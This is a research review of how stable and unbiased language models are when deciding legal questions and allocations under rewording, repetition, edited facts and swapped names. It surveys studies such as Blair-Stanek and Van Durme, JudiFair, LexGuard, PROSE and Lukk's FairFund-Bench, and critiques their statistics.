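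Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to make models less sensitive to framing. Their benchmark has 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They reworded the choices to appeal to different values, to emphasize short-term or long-term consequences, or to sound more vivid. Each rewording favored the option the model had originally rejected, so how often models changed their answers measures how easily someone could sway them, not how much ordinary variation in wording would affect them.

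Their method, VALIGN, starts by asking the model which values guide its decisions and turning its activations into a direction w. The researchers then compare the activations for original and reworded choices and find the four main directions, v₁ to v₄, in which emphasis on time and vividness moves them. When the model makes a decision, an instruction tells it to rely on its core values, and software changes its activations in two steps:

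h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ) vᵢ.

The first step pushes the activations toward the model's stated values. The second removes their components along the four framing directions. The table compares the flip rates with those for plain paraphrases, which Hwang and colleagues measured without VALIGN.

| Framing | Model | Paraphrase | Framing | Framing with VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0% | 39.9% | 12.8% |
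| Values | Mistral 7B | 21.4% | 36.3% | 31.5% |
| Values | Qwen2.5 7B | 21.5% | 47.2% | 32.5% |
| Time | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 30.2% | 13.3% |
| Time | Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Time | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.8% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Vividness | Llama 3.1 8B | 18.5% | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| Vividness | Mistral 7B | 11.3% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| Vividness | Qwen2.5 7B | 14.0% | 14.0% | 11.3% |

Vivid wording had no more effect than a plain paraphrase. Appeals to values had the largest effect, but some of them changed the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits the harm. Emphasis on time flipped the most verdicts in medical triage, up to 79% for Llama. Whether a patient needs help right now is a medical fact, so some of those flips may have been justified.

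Telling the models to be objective, or to reason step by step, seemed to make their verdicts less consistent, with overall flip rates above 50%. Two coin tosses also disagree half the time, so these instructions may have disrupted the models' answers generally rather than made them more sensitive to framing.

VALIGN helped Llama far more than Mistral. It also reduced the average flip rate of the larger Llama 3.1 70B from 86.1% to 38.2%. For the small Llama, the flip rate with VALIGN was lower than the rate for plain paraphrases without it, so the method probably makes the model's verdicts more stable in general, not just less sensitive to framing. A more stable model might also give the same verdict when the facts change.

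## Legal verdicts when the same question is repeated or reworded

A legal verdict should at least stay the same when the same question is asked again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, using 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts. The three judges had split two to one in every case, so the questions were hard. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data.

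Three models each decided who should win 20 times per question, at temperature 0. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all name the same winner.

| Model | Questions on which the winner changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

These figures depend on the number of runs. If a model picks one party 95% of the time and the other 5%, 20 runs have about a 64% chance of including both answers, but two runs have less than a 10% chance of disagreeing. On many of the questions where GPT-4o and Gemini were unstable, they named the same winner in nearly every run. Even if GPT-4o had split ten to ten on every question where it was unstable, two of its runs would have disagreed on less than a quarter of the 500 questions.

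The three models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 questions, and chance alone would produce 11 or 12, so the difficulty of a case explains only a little of the instability. However, all the cases were hard, and a set that included easy ones would probably show more overlap.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which a model had contradicted itself, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In one free-speech case, the law allowed a restriction on advertising only if it was no broader than necessary. The models found that the restriction met this standard when they upheld it and failed it when they didn't. A lawyer who saw only one of these answers couldn't have told from it that the next run might reverse the verdict.

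Claude's answers were much more stable than GPT-4o's but agreed with the courts no more often. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude predicted the court's decision slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with margins of error of about one point. Those margins are correct only if the 10,000 answers are independent, but they are 20 answers to each of 500 questions. Allowing for this would give margins closer to four points, so none of the three models was clearly better or worse than chance.

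Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also gave 50 of the questions to o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It changed its choice of winner on 14 of them (28%, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points). OpenAI fixes o1's temperature at 1. All four models tested are now old.

### Paraphrasing one fact in a human rights case

In an early test of rewording, the result depended on which sentence the researchers chose to change. Fluri and colleagues, whose 2023 paper also contains the bail experiment, took 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had a small legal language model predict, from each case's list of facts, whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. GPT-3.5-turbo then paraphrased one fact in each case, and the researchers checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

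Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, and only when the model was already close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped 50% of the "no violation" predictions. Only 7% flipped in the other direction.

A tester who had tried only random paraphrases would have thought the model was robust. But in a real dispute, lawyers choose wording to help them win, and those representing the person alleging a violation could have gained a lot by rewording the right sentence. Finding that sentence required access to the model's internal weights. Users of a commercial chatbot don't have that access, but they could try many paraphrases and keep one that works.

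### Chatbots and ordinary meaning

American judges often interpret a disputed word as an ordinary speaker of English would understand it. They usually rely on their own intuition and on dictionaries, and sometimes on surveys or large collections of text. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, suggested adding chatbots to these sources.

The issue in the case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, was whether a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline was doing "landscaping", which his insurance covered. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. ChatGPT's answer favored calling the work landscaping, while Bard's was more equivocal. Neither answer decided the case. Newsom argued that language models were worth consulting because they learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, so they may be good at predicting how people use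 words.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* recounts that Newsom entered the same prompt into Claude twice and got slightly different answers. He then asked three models for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The answers varied in length and examples, but all of them required tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Newsom argued that when answers share a "common core" like this, a judge can be more confident in them.

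A rerun of the trampoline question shows the weakness of that argument. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked two models the question ten times each in March 2025. GPT-4 said or leaned toward "yes" all ten times, while Gemini 1.5, from the line of models that replaced Bard, leaned toward "no" all ten times. Each model's answers had a common core, but the two models contradicted each other. A judge who repeated the question to only one of them would have become more confident without learning that the other disagreed.

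### Nine forms of one insurance question

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested rewording on a larger scale in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave fifteen models 138 invented insurance disputes based on real policies and asked whether the policyholder was covered. Earlier researchers had put the same disputes to more than 1,300 Americans. Each question came in nine forms, including "yes or no", "no or yes", "is he *not* covered", agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and choosing between options A and B.

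Models gave the same verdict under all nine forms of the question in only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. The share of cases in which the largest chat-trained Llama model (70 billion parameters) found coverage changed by 46 percentage points when "do you agree that he is covered" became "do you agree that he is not covered".

Requiring nine matching verdicts understates GPT-4's consistency. It gave the same verdict under at least seven forms on 125 of the 138 disputes, and under at least eight on 68. Some of the forms would also confuse people, such as "do you disagree with the following statement: John is not covered by the insurance". But even without the four forms that most often produced a different verdict from the rest, models gave the same verdict under all the remaining forms only 33% of the time.

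Much of the weaker models' inconsistency may come from a tendency to favor the word "yes" or "no", as with moral dilemmas. A model that always answers "no" denies coverage under four of the seven yes-or-no forms of the question and grants it under the other three. Three of the models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain question, so they were almost certainly not responding to the facts.

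The scoring method is another possible cause. Purushothama and colleagues took each verdict from the probabilities of the first token rather than from a written answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six general benchmarks and found that this type of scoring and rigid answer matching caused much of the apparent sensitivity to wording. Purushothama and colleagues compared their method with reading answers by hand and found their method more reliable for the models they tested. Most of those models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. The researchers chose them because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models learn from.

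The researchers also compared the models with people. Under the plain question, with the best cutoff chosen by the researchers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority human view in 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched that view in 61%. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint and it leaks through the floor, and the policy covers water damage from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did.

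This study did not include GPT-5, but Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested it in a 2026 follow-up, which Purushothama and colleagues summarize. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, but its verdicts still did not match people's closely. Each rewording is also a new run, so GPT-5 must have been fairly stable under repetition too, at least on these questions, which are much simpler than the split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used. The follow-up suggests that a newer model can be largely consistent and still misjudge how ordinary people read a contract.

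### Two thousand paraphrases of a contract dispute

Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tests models on five contract disputes, each paraphrased 2,000 times by Claude 3.5, and measures how strongly the models favor one reading over the other. Choi concluded that the models' judgments were highly sensitive to the wording, how the tester extracts an answer, and the choice of model. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially. A few may therefore have changed the question as well.

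The five disputes came from an article in which Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had proposed using language models to interpret contracts. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, reply that Choi reported how widely the models' answers spread, but not how often the verdict changed. They estimated the flip rates for GPT-4.1 from Choi's published figures:

| Dispute | Estimated share of paraphrases that flip the verdict |
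|---|---|
| Most stable | at most 1.8% |
| Second | at most 3.0% |
| Third | 2–9% |
| The two least stable | 28–52% and 31–47% |

GPT-4.1 gave consistent verdicts on three disputes, but its verdicts on the other two were split almost evenly. Arbel and Hoffman note that all five were among the most contested questions that reach appeals courts. They also criticize Choi for using two measures of confidence that disagree. For one dispute, the first measure implies that at least 28% of verdicts flip, while the second implies at most 3.5%. If the choice of measure matters that much, the low estimates in the table are uncertain too.

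Their other reply is that people vary more. Choi had also asked people and models about the ordinary meaning of words, with questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Arbel and Hoffman calculate that a typical person's answer was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, and that the three models were about as far away, at 19.7 to 24.1 points. These distances don't measure sensitivity to wording, because two people may disagree about whether a taco is a sandwich and still each give the same answer when the question is rephrased. To compare people's sensitivity to wording with the models', a researcher would have to give the same people several paraphrases.

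### Asking many ways and reporting the spread

Arbel and Hoffman argue that a model's uncertainty can at least be measured, so judges can see when to be skeptical. A judge could put a question to several models in many wordings and report how the answers divide. Rewording the question would have shown the judge that GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same verdict every time in Choi's two most stable disputes, but that its verdict depended on the phrasing in the two least stable. This is an improvement on asking once, and courts cannot easily do the same with a human judge.

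Testing a model with repeated and reworded questions takes some work. When Nielsen and colleagues repeated Newsom's 30 queries about physical restraint, the answers came to nearly 2,000 words. Nine wordings of the question would produce 270 answers, or about 18,000 words. Nielsen and colleagues recommend ChainForge, a free program that sends many prompts to several models at once and saves the results, and they have built software that highlights similar sentences. With tools like these, the queries take little effort, but someone still has to decide which differences between the answers matter. Other people may also be unable to repeat the test later, because companies replace their models. Google had replaced Bard three months before the court issued the *Snell* opinion.

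Someone must also choose the wordings, and a party can try dozens of prompts in private and show the court only the favorable ones, which critics call "prompt shopping". Arbel and Hoffman expect the opposing side to expose this, and suggest that contracts could name the model to be used in a dispute. But if each side presents a different set of reasonable wordings, the court has two spreads of answers and needs another reason to prefer one.

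The spread of models' answers can also differ from the spread of human opinion. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable in legally relevant situations. The models' answers roughly followed people's but varied less and tended to be more favorable to governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model's rating was higher than a randomly chosen person's about 94% of the time. A judge who saw the models agree on such a question could wrongly conclude that ordinary people agree too.

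Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, use the term "epistemic gap" for the possibility that the methods don't measure what their supporters say they measure. More samples and wordings can't close this gap. The critics argue that no experiment could show that a model interprets law correctly, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth.

Arbel and Hoffman answer with an experiment that has ground truth. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, practicing lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88%. Different models given different prompts also tended to agree. But when the parties had agreed on an unusual term, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, which was still better than any human group. In those contracts, models that agree may all be predicting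 the standard term, which the parties had rejected. The experiment is good evidence that models can predict what parties would have written, but it doesn't settle a case like *Snell*, where the parties wrote "landscaping" and disagree about what it covers.

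## Legal verdicts when the facts of a case are edited

A tester can also change the facts of a case to see whether a model ignores legally irrelevant details and responds to relevant ones. The bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues, an early test of the second kind, used the records of 1,560 defendants from data that the news organization ProPublica had collected to investigate a risk-scoring program. For each defendant, the researchers wrote ten altered records that were clearly worse or better than the original. They switched the current charge between a misdemeanor and a felony, or changed the number of earlier crimes.

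GPT-3.5-turbo could answer "yes", "no" or "undecided". At temperature 0, it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one for 78 defendants, or 5%. That percentage includes defendants who were granted bail on their original record and so could not show this reversal, which means the rate among those refused bail must be higher. But each defendant had several altered records, any of which could produce a reversal, so the rate per comparison was probably lower.

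The same model broke consistency rules far more often when it made forecasts. Fluri and colleagues suggest that bail decisions were easier because each description had only a few features, so the model could apply a simple and mostly consistent rule. Real case files contain many more facts.

### Sixty-five details that should not affect a sentence

Hu and colleagues built their dataset, JudiFair, from 1,100 judgments of Chinese criminal courts. They chose 65 features that should not affect sentencing, which they call labels, and gave them 161 possible values in total. They edit a case by inserting a statement such as "Defendant is female" or "Judge has no savings". JudiFair states each feature outright, unlike audits outside the courts, which often only hint at race or sex through a name. They instruct the model to follow the inserted statement if it contradicts the case file.

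Hu and colleagues report a dataset of 177,100 versions. That is exactly 1,100 × 161, so the count apparently includes the versions they left out because the feature could lawfully matter to the charge.

Of the 65 labels, 25 describe the crime, the defendant or the victim. The other 40 describe the procedure, such as the judge's religion, the level of the court, or whether the trial was broadcast online. Each model had to act as a judge and give a sentence in months, without explaining it. The main results cover 15 models, most of them small, run at temperature 0. All were released between January 2024 and January 2025.

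The first measure is how often the sentence changed at all. Hu and colleagues describe the average as "over 15%" and immediately afterwards as around 18%, but the mean of their published results is 20.6%. Two erratic models, LFM 40B (58.8%) and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 (55.1%), raise the mean considerably. The mean of the other 13 is 15.0%, and the median of all 15 is 17.3%.

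None of these figures is corrected for noise, meaning changes that would appear even if the case were not edited. A difference of a single month also counts as a change. When Hu and colleagues ran 13 models on the same edits at temperature 1, the average rose to 67%, so most of that figure is probably noise. Some of the 20.6% must be noise too, since models can vary even at temperature 0, but the study doesn't show how much.

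### Which details mattered

Hu and colleagues ran their paired regression for each of 65 details to test whether it made sentences longer or shorter. The number of details with a significant effect ranged from 12 to 39 across the 15 models. In 14 models, this was more than chance would explain. The exception was LFM 40B, with 12, since chance alone would produce 12 or more about a quarter of the time.

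Personal characteristics had significant effects more often than other details. The defendant's wealth was significant in 10 of the 13 models for which Hu and colleagues give a count, while the victim's age was significant in only one. The level of the court and restrictions on the defendant's freedom before trial were also among the labels that were most often significant. The table converts some of the published coefficients into approximate changes in sentence length. A dash means the study lists no significant effect.

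| Change | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | −3% | +6% | −4% | +11% |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5% | −11% | −2% | – |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +7% | +6% | +3% | +6% |
| High court, not primary court | +7% | +3% | +3% | +3% |
| Restrictions on freedom before trial | +6% | – | +7% | +5% |

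Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model that has learned to predict sentences may treat the court as a sign of how serious the crime was. That could be a sensible inference when predicting a sentence from incomplete facts, but a judge who has all the facts should not add months because of which court hears the case. The effect of a judge's savings is harder to explain, because Chinese judgments don't normally mention them.

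Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human judges, and that models generally treat women more leniently. Their results don't support this well. Two models in the table gave women longer sentences, and so did Gemini 1.5 Flash, by about 11%. Since the direction differs between models, no single correction for the defendant's sex would work for all of them.

These effects are small next to the models' overall errors. The models' sentences differed from the courts' by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so the models must often have been far too harsh. Newer models may do better. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, on cases from the collection that JudiFair also draws on. Its average error was at most about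 28 months, although the two studies selected and processed the cases differently.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether models were less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months, and a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both, since each error is 50 months. The researchers replaced the model's sentence in their regression with its distance from the real one. Again, 14 of the 15 models showed more significant differences than chance would explain. Unlike the test for bias, this one treats the court's sentence as the correct answer, so if the judge was biased, a fairer model will look less accurate.

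### Why erratic models looked less biased

Randomness alone could explain why Hu and colleagues found fewer biases in the more erratic models. Suppose a detail lengthens prison sentences by 2%, and a tester has 1,000 pairs of cases. If the difference in log sentence length within pairs has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√1000, or about 0.006. The effect is about three standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.025, and the same effect is less than one standard error from zero, so it is not significant.

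Raising the temperature gives more direct evidence, because it makes the same model more random. Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, had significant effects for 39 labels at temperature 0 but only about a dozen at temperature 1. The extra randomness probably hid the bias rather than making Phi 4 fairer, so a defendant would face both the bias and an arbitrary sentence.

More accurate models also showed more bias. Hu and colleagues suggest that as models learn the patterns in real judgments, they also learn the courts' prejudices. But noise could produce the same correlation without a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because an erratic model is less accurate and its biases are harder to detect.

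The correlation also depends heavily on one model. In the published results for temperature 0, the correlation between a model's average error and its number of biased labels is about −0.70. LFM 40B had both the largest error, at 111 months, and the fewest biased labels. Without it, the correlation weakens to about −0.42, which is not clearly different from zero for 14 models. So the results are weak evidence that making a model more accurate would make it more biased.

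Hu and colleagues found no significant effect of a model's release date or country of origin on bias. Larger models were not less biased. The models were all released within about a year of one another, so the findings are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

### Pairing irrelevant edits with relevant ones

JudiFair contains only irrelevant edits. Chen and colleagues published tests in May 2026 that also include relevant ones. For these, they wrote 8,000 pairs of short cases about crimes such as bribery, drug dealing and theft. Each pair comes with a list of the statutes that apply before and after the edit. In one pair, the edited version of a bribery case adds an intermediary, a purpose for the bribe, and the fact that a suspect turned himself in. Article 67 of the criminal code then applies, because it allows a lighter punishment for people who surrender.

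Combining several edits makes a failure harder to interpret. If a model misses the surrender in the bribery case, the other edits may be the reason. Relevant facts are also easier to notice in these cases because the texts are short, averaging about 135 Chinese characters, compared with nearly 900 in one of the collections of real cases that the researchers used.

Chen and colleagues measured invariance by appending deliberately misleading text to each case, such as an appeal to legal authority that doesn't exist or pressure for a particular verdict. These additions were more hostile than ordinary irrelevant edits, but they left the facts and the applicable law unchanged.

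### Checking statutes with a solver

Chen and colleagues also built LexGuard, a system that checks a model's legal conclusions with a solver, meaning a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Language models first translate each clause of the criminal code into a rule of the form

article's conditions ∧ clause's conditions ⟹ L ≤ sentence ≤ U,

where L and U are the shortest and longest sentences the clause allows. The system checks these rules for contradictions and tries them on cases with known outcomes.

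For a new case, two copies of GPT-5.2 read the file, one as prosecutor and one as defense lawyer. Each extracts facts and proposes statutes. The solver then rejects every statute whose conditions the facts don't meet. For the power-plant worker who sold 2 grams of methamphetamine, the solver tried the drug-trafficking clauses from the most severe down. It rejected the first two because the amount was too small and the third because it required serious circumstances, which left the fourth, with a maximum sentence of three years. If the two sides' facts or statutes conflict, the solver identifies the conflicting conditions and the two copies look at the file again. Each case takes about ten calls to the model and 107 seconds, and costs 8 cents.

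The defendant's wealth or sex can't influence the solver, because none of the rules mention either. They can still influence the models that extract the facts. Those models make mistakes that the solver can't catch, because it never reads the file. In the drug case, they misread the man's detentions as convictions and recorded his arrest as a voluntary surrender, which allowed a lighter sentence. The rules cover only statutes, not case law.

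| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Change alignment after relevant edits | 0.743 | 0.835 |
| Exactly the right statutes after relevant edits | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Invariance under misleading additions | 0.057 | 0.260 |
| Exactly the right choice among similar statutes | 0.586 | 0.887 |

LexGuard did better on all four measures, while simpler remedies barely helped. GPT-5.2 had a change alignment of 0.750 and an invariance of 0.040 when Chen and colleagues told it to reason through the legal elements step by step, and 0.736 and 0.074 when they gave it worked examples instead.

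The change alignment scores are hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues describe the measure in two ways. Their formula counts any change in the answer as a success, while their appendix describes an average score on the edited cases whose correct answer has changed. If that score gives credit for partly correct answers, a model can get credit without detecting the edit. Suppose the drug-trafficking article applied before the edit, and the surrender article now applies as well. A model that repeats its original answer still gets one of the two statutes right. GPT-5.2's score of 0.743 therefore doesn't mean that it detected 74% of the relevant changes.

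Invariance has the opposite problem, because it requires the whole set of statutes to stay the same. The real cases in these tests came from collections that average about five applicable statutes per case. If a model had a 90% chance of keeping each of five statutes, independently, it would keep all five only 59% of the time. GPT-5.2's score of 0.057 means that its list of statutes almost always changed, but a change to a minor provision counts as much as a change to a different crime. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the list changes when the model is given the same case twice, so some of these failures may be random variation.

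A stable answer could also be wrong. Depending on the type of misleading text added, LexGuard gave the same statutes before and after the addition in 24% to 38% of cases. But it gave exactly the right statutes in only 5% to 11% of the original cases, so most of its stable answers must have been incorrect.

### Removing the fact that makes a defendant guilty

A model that responds too little to relevant edits may convict people when the facts no longer support the charge. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. The facts establish the charge in the original version of each case, but the other version changes one decisive fact so that they no longer do. For example, the defendant may have acted in self-defense or been unable to control his actions because of a mental illness.

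A language model wrote the edits, and two people trained in criminal law independently reviewed each of the 12,564 pairs that passed automatic checks. The reviewers disagreed on whether to keep 1,492 of the pairs (12%), and a law professor made the decision for each of those.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model not trained as a chatbot, judged the charge established in both versions of 624 of the 1,147 pairs (54%) in one part of the dataset. Ordinary training on the pairs raised its score on new pairs to nearly 99%. Wang and colleagues then tested the retrained model on cases edited by removing evidence instead of adding an excuse. It still judged the charge established in 94% to 97% of the cases without enough evidence. On average, it favored guilt even when the text contained only the accusation. It had probably learned to detect the kinds of excuse in the training pairs, not to check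 whether the facts supported the charge.

Their own method, PROSE, makes a small change ΔW to some of the model's weights. Wang and colleagues first work out how the model's activations would have to shift to correct each unsupported verdict. They then choose ΔW to keep the following sum small, along with the size of ΔW itself:

‖ΔW K − T‖² + Σ ωₐ ‖ΔW Kₐ‖².

K holds the inputs to those weights for the cases that need correcting, and T holds the desired shifts. Each Kₐ holds the inputs for a group of cases that the model already judges correctly, and ωₐ sets how strongly changes to that group are penalized. The first term is small if the wrong verdicts shift as intended, and the second is small if the correct verdicts stay the same.

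Among the test pairs on which the original Qwen model had found the charge established both times, PROSE got both verdicts right 76% of the time. For GLM-4-9B, another small model, the figure was 62%. Wang and colleagues also compared PROSE with simply making the model more lenient, using a uniform shift toward "not established" that corrected the same share of wrongful findings. The uniform shift overturned 17.5% of Qwen's correct findings that a charge was established, while PROSE overturned 8.5%.

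The improvement carried over only partly to the cases with missing evidence. Qwen accepted 46% of unsupported charges in one collection, down from 85%, and 50% in the other, down from 63%. In both, it rejected about 14% of well-supported charges, up from under 4%.

### Victims, prestige and human judgment

The tests so far compare models with the law or with themselves, so they don't show whether people would do better. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) adapted scenarios from earlier research on people and gave them to five models from 2025, aiming for ten usable answers per version.

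One scenario tests the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of people's character because someone has harmed them. A student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The student behaves the same way in both versions, so her moral character should get the same rating. The other scenarios test "halo" effects, in which a favorable trait such as prestige influences an unrelated judgment. They compare a prestigious employer and an ordinary one, each accused of discrimination; a doctor and a receptionist who each steal from patients; and expert witnesses from Yale and Ohio State in a capital case.

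| | Rise in victim's character rating (9-point scale) | Damages: prestigious company ÷ ordinary | Sentence: doctor minus receptionist | Death-sentence rating: Ohio State minus Yale (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8 months | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2 months | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1.6 | −1 month | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 13 months | 0.4 |
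| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 | refused | refused |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3.0 | −3 months | 0.1 |

Four of the five models favored the victim more than people did. Most had weaker halo effects than people, although DeepSeek's was stronger for occupation and Gemini's was about the same for the company.

The human figures come from separate studies with different materials, so the comparison is rough. The threefold difference in damages, for instance, comes from an analysis of real lawsuits, in which prestigious companies may also have been richer or have treated more employees badly. Prestige may be relevant in some scenarios, too. A doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist who does the same, and American federal sentencing guidelines allow a longer sentence for abusing a position of trust.

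Individual answers varied widely. Gemini's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and the death-sentence ratings ranged from 3 to 9 within models. With about ten answers per version and no margins of error, differences of a few tenths of a point in the last column could easily be due to chance. The variation between runs could matter far more to a defendant than the expert's university.

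Liu also tested whether models think less of a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy, as people tend to. Liu reports no such penalty, but only the two ChatGPT models rated both kinds of victim, because the others refused to judge at least one version. Both models gave every victim the maximum rating of 9. ChatGPT 5 Instant also gave 9 to the woman in the version without an assault, so it could not have rated a victim any higher to show sympathy. A separate experiment on a war-crimes case varied sympathy for the accused, along with precedent.

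## Decisions when only a person's race, sex or name is changed

Hu and colleagues tested models as judges by writing a defendant's sex or wealth into the case file. In hiring, lending and medicine, researchers often change only a name, because a résumé rarely states the applicant's race. They took this method from experiments on human employers.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They gave half the résumés distinctively White names, such as Greg Baker, and the other half distinctively African-American names, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with African-American names. Because they assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications can't explain the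 gap.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common in one racial group, then asked people in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records but didn't strike many people that way. Names can also suggest social class, so they compared callback rates with the education of mothers who had chosen each name and found little relationship.

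A tester can give a language model the same résumé under every name, because the model can judge each version in a separate conversation. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Two versions of a case that differ in a single feature are called a counterfactual pair, and testers usually check them for invariance, meaning that the model judges both the same way.

### Counterfactual fairness

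A similar-sounding standard asks for something different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A be the protected attribute, such as race, X the person's other observed features, and U the unobserved background factors that help to determine X. Let Ŷ(a) be the prediction the person would receive if A were a. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every outcome y and every other possible value a′,

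P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

A name swap holds X fixed. In the counterfactual world, everything that race influences may change too, including the person's school, neighborhood and job.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a driver's preference for red is X = U + A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. A driver with U = 2 and A = 1 then has X = 3.

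An insurer who sets the price by X alone will pass a test that swaps the race label, because race isn't in the formula. But the price is not counterfactually fair, because X would have been 2 if the driver had belonged to another race. An insurer who uses X − A charges only for aggressiveness, which is 2 whichever race the driver belongs to. That price is counterfactually fair, but it fails the swap test because changing the label without changing the car raises the result from 2 to 3.

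Applying the stricter standard requires a causal model of how race affects the rest of a person's life. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that this involves choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider. A name swap avoids that choice, but it can't detect a model that gives lower scores to everyone from a mostly Black neighborhood, whatever their name.

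### Conflicting results from older models

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, such as approving a loan or issuing a visa. They varied the person's age, sex and race and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes", which was always the better outcome for the person. The model favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't White, and it disfavored people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when a name was the only sign of race. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal reduced the differences considerably.

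The result was the opposite when dialect signaled race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models judged speakers of African American English and speakers of standard American English. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English low-prestige jobs, convict them of a crime and sentence them to death. Larger models and those trained with human feedback showed less open prejudice but more prejudice based on dialect. A model could therefore do well on a test that states race outright and still penalize people for the way they write.

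*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favored women or minorities, four found that models penalized them, and two had mixed results. In one of the mixed audits, the models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but offered them lower salaries when considering candidates one at a time. Lukk suspects that the question format explains much of the disagreement.

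### Dividing aid among people in need

Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education and combined them with names from four racial groups and two sexes to make 600 requests. Fourteen models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, or divided $10,000 among them.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05. In the rankings, this direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 places behind White claimants, equivalent to one in fifteen dropping a place. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places behind, but the margin of error just included zero, and Black claimants showed no clear difference.

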